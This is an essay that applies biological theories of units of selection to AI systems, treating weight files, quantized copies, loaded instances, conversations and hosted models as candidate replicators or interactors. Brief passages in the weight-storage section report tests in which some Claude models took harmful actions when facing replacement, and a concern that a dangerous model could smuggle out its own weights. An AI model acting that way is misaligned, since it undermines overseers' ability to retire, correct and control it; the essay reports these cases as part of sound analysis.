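# Candidate units of selection in AI systems: weights, checkpoints, instances and personas

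## How biologists decide what is being selected

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity that plays a defined role in natural selection. Researchers have argued for genes, organisms and groups of organisms as units, and for more than forty years they have also disagreed about what the question means. Natural selection involves several roles, such as being copied, living or dying, and having offspring, and one entity rarely fills them all. In familiar animals, these roles are so closely linked that for most purposes biologists don't need to separate them.

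A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, exists as a file of numbers, as copies of that file loaded on many computers at once, and as millions of separate conversations. People copy some of these things, alter others and delete many. Whether this counts as natural selection, and what is being selected if it does, depends on definitions that biologists and philosophers developed for genes, moths and viruses.

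### Three conditions, and some moths

The peppered moth has a pale form and a dark form. Birds find the pale moths more easily on bark blackened by industrial soot, so fewer pale moths live to breed. Moths inherit their colour, so the dark form becomes more common over the generations.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles, all of which the moths satisfy. Individuals in a population differ, as dark and pale moths do. The differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, which Lewontin summed up as the heritability of fitness. He wrote that a population will evolve as long as these principles hold.

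The last condition, as Lewontin first worded it, is stricter than necessary, because only the trait has to be heritable, not fitness. Suppose the soot clears just after one generation has bred. Colour no longer affects survival among the new moths, so there are no differences in fitness to inherit, but the dark form is still more common than it was. Godfrey-Smith (2007) makes this point in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, using tall and short individuals. Lewontin dropped the requirement that fitness be heritable in his later versions.

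Organisms can also differ in how fast they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has exactly two offspring, so counting offspring per individual misses the difference. Type A multiplies by 2 each day and type B by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32.

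The conditions don't require variation to arise at random. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural selection and a breeder's choices has no theoretical importance within biology. Both points matter for AI, where engineers produce most of the variation on purpose and customers do much of the choosing.

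Lewontin's conditions do not mention DNA. He took them to apply to anything that meets them, whatever its material, and people have since applied them to business firms and to the chemistry that preceded life. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024) reviews these extensions and reports a recurring objection. Researchers who study firms in this way treat a set of similar organisations as a population, whereas a population of moths is held together by interbreeding and common descent. It is often unclear how a firm reproduces, or which firm is the parent of which. Similarly, a thousand chatbots may resemble one another without having the parent-offspring relations that the conditions presuppose.

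### Replicators and vehicles

A moth lives briefly and no later moth is quite like it, but the gene variant that darkens its wings can last for thousands of generations as copies. The biologist Richard Dawkins developed the idea of the replicator from this contrast, defining it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists the three basic properties he gave replicators: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity refers to the line of copies, since no single molecule lasts long. In Dawkins's terms, the moth is a vehicle, a fairly discrete thing that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them.

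Dawkins did not count the moth as a replicator, even though moths produce moths, for two reasons. Sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and creates a new one. Changes to a moth's own structure are also not passed on, so a moth that tears a wing has offspring with whole wings. For a species that reproduces asexually, Dawkins was willing to treat the entire genome as one replicator, but still not the organism.

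He also sorted replicators in two ways, which Lloyd describes in *Units and Levels of Selection* (2008). The first is by whether a replicator could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies. A germ-line replicator could, and a dead-end replicator could not. The DNA in a chicken's egg belongs to the germ line, while the DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead end, however often the wing cells divide. The second is by whether a replicator has some influence on its own chances of being copied. An active replicator does, and a passive one does not, as with DNA that no cell ever reads and that has no effect on the body.

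In the moth, the dark-wing variant inside an egg cell is both active and germ-line. It will darken the wings of the moth that grows from the egg, which affects whether the variant is passed on. A stretch of DNA in the same egg that no cell ever reads is passive, because it has no effect on whether it is copied. Every gene in a wing cell is a dead-end replicator, because the moth's offspring don't inherit copies from that cell. Dawkins cared most about active germ-line replicators, because he expected the living world to be full of adaptations that preserve them.

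Selection can occur even in lineages that are bound to end. When an infection enters the body, immune cells called B-cells mutate at a very high rate, and those whose antibodies happen to fit the invader multiply. Their descendants mutate again and the fit improves. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a process with all the characteristics of selection, confined to one body. The improvements are lost when the animal dies, except that mothers of some species pass on some of the immune machinery to their young, who soon clear it from their bodies.

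### Two answers to one question

The philosopher David Hull noticed that Dawkins's replicators had two roles. They produced copies of themselves, and they influenced the survival of those copies through their effects on bodies and behaviour. Hull kept the word "replicator" for the first role and defined it as an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication. He introduced the word "interactor" for the second and defined it as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

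Replacing "vehicle" with "interactor" removed some assumptions. A vehicle contains replicators, which built it through growth from an embryo. Hull's interactor need not contain what gets copied or be built by it. Some stretches of DNA spread through a genome because of their own molecular properties, so they are both interactors and replicators. Biologists have also studied groups of animals as interactors, and some have argued that whole species can be interactors.

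When a bird spots a pale moth on a dark trunk, it eats the whole moth, so the moth is the interactor. The replicator is the gene variant for pale wings, which becomes rarer as birds eat the moths that carry it. The question "What is the unit of selection?" therefore has two correct answers, and people who answer "the gene" and "the moth" may agree about every fact of the case.

Lloyd separates two further questions that are often asked using the same phrase: who benefits from selection in the long run, and which entity ends up with adaptations. She considers it the most common error in this field to find an interactor at some level and conclude that adaptations exist at that level too. The moths show why this does not follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the dark moths were already within the population's range of variation,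 and selection only made them more frequent. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, selection over many generations produced new beak shapes outside the ancestral population's range. Like the dark moths, an AI model might become widespread because people prefer it, without selection having shaped any of its features.

### Selection without exact copies

Dawkins and Hull both made faithful copying central. Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can do without it, and a small calculation shows how.

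In a simplified example, each moth has only one parent and a wing score from 0 for white to 10 for black. Five moths score 2 and five score 8, so the average is 5. Inheritance is poor, and each offspring lands halfway between its parent's score and the population average, so moths at 8 have young at 6.5 and moths at 2 have young at 3.5. Birds eat enough pale moths that each dark one leaves three young and each pale one leaves one. The next generation then has fifteen moths at 6.5 and five at 3.5, which raises the average to 5.75 even though no offspring matches its parent. If all the moths had bred equally, the average would have stayed at 5.

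The rise follows a rule that animal breeders use, in which the change in the average equals the strength of selection times the heritability of the trait. Heritability here means the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents. It is 1 for perfect transmission, 0 for none, and 0.5 in this example. The parents, counted once per offspring, average 6.5, which is 1.5 above the starting average. The strength of selection is therefore 1.5, and the average rises by half of that, or 0.75.

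On Godfrey-Smith's account, selection requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. A moth with a trait value of 8 differs by 1.5 from its own young and by an average of 2.25 from the new generation as a whole, which is enough for selection. Replicators then seem to be the special case in which heritability is perfect. Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, describes the two approaches as rival research programmes and calls the one that descends from Lewontin less demanding and more generally useful.

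Godfrey-Smith sees no reason why selection in general should require exact copying at some lower level. A defender of replicators can reply that real moths inherit their colour through genes, which are copied almost exactly. That is true, but Godfrey-Smith's claim is not limited to moths. Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, adds that the accurate copying of DNA is itself a product of evolution, so evolution could never have begun if it had required accurate copying from the start.

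Fidelity still affects how far selection can go. In the example, the gap between dark and pale shrinks from 6 points to 3 in one generation. If it kept halving each generation, selection would soon have almost nothing to act on unless new variation arose. Griesemer himself thinks complex bodies may have needed a rise in fidelity.

The conditions can also hold without producing any change. Suppose every young moth is 0.75 points paler than the rule above predicts. Dark moths still leave more young, and darker parents still have darker offspring, yet the average stays at exactly 5 in the new generation. Godfrey-Smith takes the idea of such a bias from the philosopher Robert Brandon and concludes that Lewontin's recipe is an approximation that holds in most cases but not all.

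### Reproducers

If exact copying is unnecessary, something else must connect generations. Griesemer proposed the reproducer, which requires both development and material overlap between parent and offspring.

Material overlap means that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. A moth's egg is a piece of its mother and contains her yolk and cell machinery as well as her chromosomes. Griesemer, who writes that "in biology you follow the stuff," contrasts a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. The photocopy may look far more like the original, but only the torn half contains any of it.

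He has a practical reason for caring about matter. A parent that passes on working parts also passes on the ability to use them, as when an egg carries much of its own copying machinery. A blueprint alone is useless unless the receiver already has the equipment to act on it. A photocopier, for example, can duplicate a page only because the machine is much more complicated than the page and has repair staff and parts suppliers to support it.

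Griesemer defines development minimally, as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. A newly hatched caterpillar, for example, cannot breed until it has grown, pupated and emerged as a moth. An entity therefore reproduces when it makes new entities, partly from its own material, that can acquire the capacity to do the same. Griesemer allows for a limiting case, which he calls null development, in which a new entity can reproduce as soon as it exists. He offers as a possible example a chemical cycle whose products keep the cycle going.

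Viruses pose a problem for the requirement of material overlap. A retrovirus such as HIV enters a cell and has its genetic sequence written into the cell's DNA. The cell later makes new virus particles, both their genetic material and their protein coats, from its own supplies. Unless some material happens to be recycled, nothing in the new particle was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses plainly evolve, so Godfrey-Smith (2009) concludes in *Reproduction and Individuality* that Darwinian evolution does not need material overlap, even if most living things show it. He also doubts that development is required, since a virus can be said to develop only in a stretched sense of the word.

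Griesemer addressed the challenge in a conference paper, *Scaffolded Development* (2013), and the two philosophers still disagree over what counts as a material bond between generations. The retrovirus seems a strong counterexample to any claim that selection requires overlap. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that overlap distinguishes biological reproduction from other ways of multiplying. Griesemer also uses overlap in this way, to separate biological evolution from much of what people call cultural evolution.

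Godfrey-Smith's own working definition is looser. He defines reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by particular existing individuals of the same broad kind. Each part of this definition has borderline cases. When a strawberry plant sends out a runner, it is hard to say whether a new plant has appeared or the old one has grown. A prion, the misfolded protein behind mad cow disease, makes other proteins misfold in the same way, and it is unclear whether this creates something new or only changes the shape of something that already existed.

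Within this broad category, Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, distinguishes three basic forms by where the machinery of reproduction lies. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it divides using its own machinery, though it needs food and suitable surroundings. A moth is a collective reproducer because it consists of cells that can also reproduce. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers because they depend on outside machinery, in both cases a cell's. The boundaries are not sharp. Animal and plant cells are somewhat collective as well as simple, because they contain mitochondria, small energy-producing bodies that descend from free-living bacteria and still multiply partly on their own schedule.

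For collectives there is the added problem of telling the reproduction of the whole from the mere multiplication of its parts. A herd of buffalo grows and splits in two. Has the herd reproduced, or only the buffalo? Godfrey-Smith looks for three marks, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- a bottleneck, where the life cycle narrows to a single cell or at least to something small, so that a slight change at the start can affect everything that grows from it
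- a division between parts that can found a new whole and parts that cannot
- a general integration of the collective, with some division of labour

The moth has all of these, while the herd has hardly any. A caterpillar changes almost beyond recognition when it becomes a moth, and many of its cells die, but this is transformation rather than reproduction because one caterpillar can become only one moth. Godfrey-Smith points out that if its members could not multiply, a population could show differences in fitness only by shrinking.

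He applies the same test for a unit of selection to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas. The entities must vary, pass on traits when they reproduce, and differ in reproductive success. Entities can meet these conditions and still matter very little to evolution. For example, groups of animals may occasionally split and pass on their peculiarities while nearly all the important evolution happens among the animals inside them.

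### The parts of an AI system

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of calculations that use them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. During training, software runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and later on exercises with graded answers, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. From time to time it saves all the weights to disk in a file called a checkpoint. A developer may keep many checkpoints from a single training run and release only one.

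A checkpoint is a file that does nothing until it is loaded and run on a computer. Suppose a public library wants an assistant to answer readers' questions. Its technicians load the file into the memory of a computer with suitable chips, creating a loaded copy of the model. If demand is high, they can load the same file on ten machines. Each loaded copy can serve many readers at once, and each reader has a separate conversation, which is a growing text that the model processes to produce the next reply. Ordinary use does not alter the weights. Engineers use the word "instance" for a running process, a loaded copy and sometimes a single conversation, so a count of instances is ambiguous unless it specifies which is meant.

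Two kinds of text shape what the assistant does. The library writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. It gives the assistant's name, its manner and the subjects it should avoid. The software may also keep a memory file of notes from earlier conversations, which it feeds into later ones. These texts can make two assistants with identical weights behave quite differently, and anyone with access to either text can copy it separately from the model.

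If the library also wants the assistant to order books, it needs an agent, which is a model together with a program that lets the model's output have effects. The program passes the model's instructions to tools such as a web browser, returns the results as new text, and repeats this until the task is done. The developer trained the model from a training recipe, which consists of the code, settings and selection of data. A developer who runs the same recipe twice from different random starting numbers gets two models that behave much alike, though almost every weight differs between them.

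Whether a model's weights are better described as its genotype, meaning what is inherited, or as part of its phenotype, meaning the features that develop from the genotype, depends on what people copy and what they rebuild from scratch in a particular case. The weights resemble a genotype because they are easy to copy and largely determine the model's behaviour, which would then be the phenotype. But they are also the product of long training, as a moth's body is the product of long development, and in that respect the training recipe looks more like the inherited part.

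### Four questions for every case

Biological definitions of a unit of selection differ on which properties are essential, so it would be hasty to pick one as the test for software. Their differences do show which properties to examine.

1. What is copied, and how exactly? In the moth it is the gene, almost letter for letter, while wing colour as such only tends to recur. Selection can work with either, but poor copying limits how much it can build up.

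2. What meets the environment as a whole? The bird takes or misses an entire moth. For an AI system one has to find the thing that a user keeps or abandons, or that an operator runs or shuts down, and this may be something other than the thing that gets copied.

3. Does the parent take part in making the offspring? A moth forms its eggs from its own body. A virus supplies no lasting matter, but it sets the cell's machinery to work. A page in a photocopier contributes only its pattern, and somebody else presses the button. Griesemer would draw the line for reproduction after the moth, and Godfrey-Smith certainly admits the virus.

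4. Do new differences reach later generations that reproduce in turn? A mutation in a moth's egg cell can do so, and a mutation in its wing cannot. Both halves of the question count. A change may fail to pass to the offspring at all, as a torn wing does, or it may pass to offspring that leave none of their own.

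## A released weight file and its running copies

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Google released one, Gemma 4 31B, in spring 2026 under a licence that lets people copy, alter and share it. It is a convenient first case because people copy it as an ordinary file that anyone can inspect.

The file is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Google's *gemma-4-31B-it* stores the weights in two parts of 49.8 and 12.8 gigabytes (GB), or 62.6 GB in total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists 30.7 billion weights, also called parameters, for the model and about 550 million more for the component that processes images. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the roughly 31.25 billion weights account for about 62.5 GB.

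Several much smaller files come with the weights. One is the chat template, code that formats a conversation like the training examples. Five months after the release, contributors had revised the template, but the weight files had not changed since Google uploaded them. Two people who downloaded Gemma, one in spring and one in autumn, could therefore have identical weights and still see somewhat different behaviour. The following discussion of exact copying applies only to the weights.

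### Exact copies and rounded copies

When the public library from the previous section downloads Gemma, its computer receives about 500 billion bits. The technicians can check them with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the entire file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing one bit anywhere in the file gives a completely different result. If the library's hash matches the original's, the technicians can treat the two files as identical; otherwise, they delete the copy and try again. The thousandth copy in a chain can therefore be as accurate as the first, whereas a moth's cells proofread their DNA but still miss a few errors.

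Many people don't have a machine with enough memory for 62.6 GB of weights, so they use a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the quantizing program divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.33 both become 0.3, and nobody can recover the difference from the new file.

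The table gives the sizes for Gemma's 31.25 billion weights beside the memory Google recommends for loading the model. Google's figures also allow for other things that have to be in memory.

| Bits per weight | Calculated size of the weights | Memory Google recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5 GB | 69.9 GB |
| 8 | 31.3 GB | 34.9 GB |
| 4 | 15.6 GB | 17.5 GB |

Real quantized files vary more than this, because programs keep some parts of a model at higher precision. *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, uploaded by an individual called bartowski, contains 26 quantized versions of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 16-bit file is 54.66 GB. The quantized files range from 29.12 GB to 9.39 GB, and the smallest uses less than 3 bits per weight. The uploader rates the largest of them "extremely high quality" and the smallest "very low quality".

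Red Hat AI's *gemma-4-31B-it-NVFP4* is a copy of Gemma with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the company ran the same tests on both versions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, the score fell from 85.4 to 84.5. On a set of mathematics problems it fell from 89.4 to 85.1, but by less than one point when the model could reason at length before answering. The rounded copy scored higher on a programming test with reasoning, 77.9 against 74.3, probably by chance, since Red Hat averaged only three runs.

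The weights change by more than these scores suggest. For Alibaba's model, FriendliAI's *All quantizations of this model* puts the average error at 2.6% in an 8-bit format, and at 9.5% and 11.8% in two 4-bit formats. If Gemma's weights shift by a similar amount, a copy can behave much like the original even when its weights are off by about a tenth.

In the moth example with poor inheritance, the gap between dark and pale halved with every generation. Quantization instead resembles a single large mutation followed by perfect inheritance. The loss happens once, when somebody converts the file. After that, people make exact copies of the smaller file, which has its own hash.

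Some low-precision weight files, though, are originals. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with most of its weights already at 4 or 8 bits. Google also offers versions of Gemma that it trained with simulated rounding to compensate for the lost precision. Those are new sets of weights, so it would be misleading to call them bad copies of the old one.

### One file, 100 loaded copies, 6,400 conversations

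Suppose a national library service loads the Gemma file 100 times, and each loaded copy serves 64 readers at once. There is 1 individual if we count files, 100 if we count loaded copies, and 6,400 if we count conversations. Engineers might use "instance" for either a loaded copy or a conversation.

A loaded copy's weights and the conversations it serves take up separate parts of memory. The weights are held once, however many users the copy serves. Each conversation has its own memory, where the software keeps intermediate results, and this grows with the text. According to Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, the 4-bit weights take up 17 to 20 GB, but the total reaches 37 to 40 GB with a conversation of the maximum length. One very long conversation can therefore need about as much memory as the weights. Most conversations are far shorter. Red Hat ran its tests with 32 requests at a time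 to one served model.

The three counts can also change independently. If the library service buys faster machines and runs 50 loaded copies with 128 readers on each, the number of loaded copies halves but the other two counts stay the same. When the readers go home at night, the number of conversations drops to zero, but the 50 copies remain loaded. A claim that "the AI population doubled" therefore has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies which count doubled. Researchers who model AI evolution choose different units. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat the instance as the individual, while Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses the whole trained model.

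Even the count of 1 depends on a choice to treat all identical files as the same thing, as biologists do when they speak of one gene variant that exists as millions of molecules. Counting the individual copies is harder. Google's *Gemma 4* showed 9,794,751 downloads of the model in June 2026, but automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, and people delete files, so nobody knows how many copies exist.

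### Who or what meets the environment

The weight file fits Hull's definition of a replicator, because a copy has the same sequence of bits and can itself be copied. In Dawkins's terms, the file on Hugging Face belongs to the germ line. The weights in the memory of a library machine are normally a dead end, because they vanish when the machine shuts down and the technicians load them again from disk. Software can write the contents of memory back to a file, but operators don't usually do this.

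A released weight file contributes very little to its own copying. A server can send it to a million people without anyone running the model. The file supplies a pattern, like the page in a photocopier. None of its material goes into the copy, so it does not reproduce in Griesemer's sense.

The file is an *active* replicator if it influences its own chances of being copied. This happens when something built from it, the interactor, does well or badly in the world and people make more or fewer copies of the file as a result. Three things could be the interactor.

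A loaded copy has the cohesion that Hull required, since a crash stops all 64 of its conversations together. But the 100 loaded copies of Gemma contain the same weights, so when one outlasts another, the cause is usually the hardware, and no file gains copies relative to another. If the library service instead runs Gemma on 50 machines and a rival model on 50, then moves machines to whichever model readers prefer, the success of a file's loaded copies leads to more loaded copies of that file, though not necessarily to new downloads.

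Readers at the library deal with the model through conversations, but a single conversation hardly affects the weight file. Nobody copies the weights because the model answered a question about parking well, and the file loses nothing if a reader closes the window in irritation. Conversations matter in bulk, when thousands of poor ones lead the library to change models. A single conversation seems more like one of a moth's encounters with a bird than like a moth, and most of these encounters have no consequences.

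The deployed product is the whole assistant, which consists of the weights, the chat template, the system prompt and the tool that searches the catalogue. The library keeps or abandons these parts together. If the assistant does well, other libraries may ask which model it uses and download the same file. The product is the strongest of the three candidates for the interactor because its success can cause people to copy the file.

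The claim is imperfect. Readers may love the assistant for its catalogue search, in which case the weights spread because of a feature they don't provide. Also, a moth keeps the same genes for life, but the technicians can replace Gemma with another model while keeping the assistant's name and manner. The product's success then helps a different file spread.

People also copy weight files before they have tried any product. The uploader bartowski advises users who want speed to pick a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than their graphics card's memory, so someone with a 16 GB card would choose the 14.61 GB version. The file's own size therefore affects how often people copy it. For that one trait, the file may be both replicator and interactor, like some stretches of DNA.

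### Why a conversation leaves the weights alone

To produce a reply, the software calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text by combining the weights with numbers that represent the conversation so far. It picks one piece, adds it to the conversation and repeats the calculation. Ordinary serving software does not run the training step that adjusts the weights.

If a reader tells the assistant that the local history shelves have moved upstairs, the assistant will use this for the rest of that conversation, but the next reader's conversation will start without it. Dalla Riva describes this limit mathematically. In his framework, text supplied during a conversation does not enable a model with frozen weights to make new distinctions between states of the world, whereas changing the weights for each task can alter which distinctions it can make.

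The relationship between a released weight file and its running copies looks much like that between germ line and body in animals. Nothing that happens in a conversation changes the file, just as a torn wing does not change a moth's eggs. A loaded copy contains the full set of weights, as the wing cells contain the moth's genes, but the next generation normally comes from neither the copy nor the wing.

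Running copies can affect later weight files if somebody keeps the transcripts. The library could save 10,000 conversations, select those that readers rated as helpful and use them to fine-tune Gemma. The new file would then carry traces of what happened while the old one was in use. This can also happen without anyone planning it. Dalla Riva points out that text written by models enters the training data of future models. Those models need not be descendants of the one that wrote the text, and Gemma's text may well end up in the training data of a rival.

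The old file does not change in any of these cases, because training on transcripts produces a new file. A single file is completely separate from its conversations, a fuller separation than in any animal. Across a series of models, this separation lasts only as long as developers choose not to train on what earlier models wrote.

### Sorting files and building new ones

One could object that exact copying leaves no variation for selection to act on. Lewontin's conditions start with variation, and 100 copies of one file have none. Even if the copies belong to two or three different files, selection can only make one more common and another rarer, as in a population that has stopped mutating. It can't produce anything new. For example, the memory in people's machines selects among the 26 quantized versions by size, but one uploader had made the whole range beforehand.

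The objection is correct for copies of a single file, but it has less force for released models as a whole, because new variants keep arriving and people copy them very unequally. Hugging Face's *Models* listed 3,192,960 public models in October 2026. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the site's summer report, reports growth from 2.43 to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of the year. According to the article, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of them, roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

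Unequal copying alone isn't selection for a trait. A model can get millions of downloads, whatever its behaviour, because its developer is famous or because popular software uses it by default. Size does seem to affect downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all past downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Small models run on ordinary computers, which probably explains much of this difference, though some of them may have had more years to collect downloads.

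Selection can build new adaptations only if people also start from the files that have done well, keep what made them popular and change something else. There are signs that people do this. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). On Hugging Face's October list, the original Qwen3.8-27B had 7.52 million downloads, and one user's modified version already had 1.73 million. Modified versions supply the variation that exact copies lack, though whether a modified model is an offspring of the original or a later stage of it is a separate problem.

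The broader warnings about AI evolution depend on a supply of new designs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will influence which AIs people copy and which fall out of use. In his scenario, companies adapt AI agents to many different tasks, weaker companies copy the designs of stronger ones, and generations follow each other quickly. Exact copying can spread a successful design in this scenario, but new designs have to come from another source.

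### Weights in storage

If Google took down its download page for Gemma, the model would still exist on other people's disks. By contrast, a company that runs a model only on its own computers can retire it completely, so that every request fails. The weights may then stay in storage, where nobody loads them or copies them except as a backup. They are dormant replicators, like seeds in a seed bank. They leave no descendants while in storage, but they remain capable of producing them.

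Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited users who value a particular model, researchers who want to study old ones, tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement, and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 retired versions, and the company hoped to make past models public again at some point.

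A promise to preserve the weights of every released model involves no selection, because a model's traits make no difference to whether its weights survive. Traits can, however, affect whether a model remains available to use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. It chose this model partly because many users and researchers found its character compelling, and it made no such promise for the others. The behaviour of Opus 3 therefore helped to keep copies of it running, but their survival has not produced any new variant.

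Users were just as attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October, one of them proposed that the company publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, these users would have downloaded it. But only people at OpenAI could copy the weight file, so the model's popularity could not produce any copies without their consent.

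In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights. If a model were so dangerous that the company had to shut it down quickly, somebody could steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. One reply suggests keeping such weights offline and in isolation, as laboratories keep their remaining vials of smallpox.

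## Models that need people and data centres to be copied

Most people who use a language model never have a copy of its weights. They send text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the company's computers run the model and return a reply. Only the operator can copy a hosted model, usually by loading it onto more machines.

Suppose the national library service stops running Gemma itself and rents a hosted model. One morning in exam season, readers send three times as many questions as usual. The operator's scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines, finds 20 idle ones and loads the weight file onto each from central storage. Within half an hour the model has 20 more loaded copies, which the scheduler clears from memory that evening. Some copies may exist for even less time. *What Does AI Want?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the AI researcher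 Eric Drexler, who describes systems that call up dozens of models on demand for short-lived tasks.

The model contributed to its own copying only by giving answers that readers wanted. Whether such copying counts as reproduction depends largely on whether one thinks viruses reproduce, since they cannot copy themselves either.

### What a cell does for a virus

A virus particle outside a cell is about as inert as a weight file on a disk. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) counts both viruses and genes as scaffolded reproducers because they rely on a cell's machinery to be copied. A cell copies its own genes when it divides, but the viruses it copies come from outside.

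The table compares a data centre with the cell that a retrovirus such as HIV infects.

| In the data centre | What it does for the model | Nearest counterpart for a retrovirus |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps the master file and sends out copies | The cell's DNA, which holds the viral sequence |
| Scheduler | Chooses a machine and starts the loading | The viral sequence, together with signals inside the cell |
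| Chips and memory | Hold the new copy and run it | The cell's enzymes, raw materials and energy |
| Engineers | Build and repair the machines, and choose which models they run | None, because a cell maintains itself |
| Customer demand | Limits how many copies are worth running | The supply of cells that the virus can infect |

AI models are stored much as some viruses are. A viral sequence can stay in a cell's DNA for years and serve as the master copy for many new virus particles.

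The comparison with viruses is weaker for chips. A cell builds each virus particle from fresh molecules, so each particle is a new object. Loading a model only changes the electrical state of existing memory, which may later hold something else. Godfrey-Smith finds prions very dubious as reproducers for a similar reason.

Viruses have no counterpart to the engineers who maintain data centres, because the cells that host them repair themselves and divide. Data centres don't reproduce, so people have to build each one. The nearest self-reproducing thing that a hosted model depends on is therefore the human population.

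Demand limits the number of loaded copies of a model, much as the supply of vulnerable cells limits a virus. A model's answers affect how many customers it has, just as a virus's coat proteins affect which cells it can enter. But demand also depends on price, advertising and long contracts, which are not features of the weights.

The comparison with viruses is weakest for the scheduler. A viral sequence causes the cell to make viral proteins, but a model's weights don't affect the scheduler, which would load a rival's model or a file of random numbers in the same way.

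### The virus and the photocopied page

The verb "reproduce" can mean to have offspring, as rabbits do, or to make a copy of something else, as a printer does with a painting. A sceptic can say that a hosted model is like the painting, because the operator makes the copies.

The usual reply is that no organism builds itself unaided. A caterpillar needs leaves, and a human embryo needs a womb. DNA does nothing alone either. Some critics, including Lewontin, took talk of self-replicating genes to mean that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no biologist has ever believed this. Every Red Delicious apple tree descends from one tree in Iowa, which growers copied by taking cuttings. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel makes the same argument about AI, noting that parasites use hosts built by other organisms' genes.

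Programs that lose the ability to copy themselves can still evolve, as some did in the ecologist Tom Ray's program Tierra. Tierra held a population of small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Selection favoured shorter programs, which took less time to copy. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, some programs then began to run the copying code in their neighbours. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes these as parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and reports that immunity and parasites of the parasites followed.

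The reply seems right but incomplete. If a thing can count as reproducing even when it needs outside help, then a page in a photocopier reproduces too, since the copy is the same kind of thing as the original and inherits its smudges. Something other than self-sufficiency has to separate the virus from the page. Passing on matter can't be the difference, because retroviruses reproduce without doing so.

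A virus differs from a photocopied page in that its contents help run the machinery that copies it. A retrovirus carries an enzyme that turns its RNA into DNA, and its genes direct the cell to make new coats. If a random sequence of the same length replaced the viral one, the cell would make no viruses. A photocopier works equally well whatever text is on the page.

Some "jumping genes" in human DNA show the same thing on a smaller scale. The cell copies the gene into a strand of RNA and makes a couple of proteins from it. These proteins attach to the strand, carry it back into the nucleus, cut the cell's DNA and insert a new copy of the gene. The gene encodes the proteins that insert it but depends on the cell for materials and most of the equipment.

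A page that cannot copy itself can still affect how often people copy it. If an office worker pins up a good cake recipe, colleagues will photocopy it but not the memo beside it. The recipe is an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. A hosted model is more like the recipe than like a virus, because its answers attract customers but its weights do not control the equipment that copies them.

The other difference is the shape of the family tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the replicator idea, from Sterelny and two colleagues, in which copies have to be copies of copies. If a virus particle leads to ten new infections, and each infection leads to ten more, the fourth round produces 10,000 infections, all four generations from the founder. A mutation at any step can pass to all the infections that descend from it. An operator can also load a model 10,000 times, but every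 loaded copy comes straight from the master file, so an error introduced while loading one copy isn't passed to any other.

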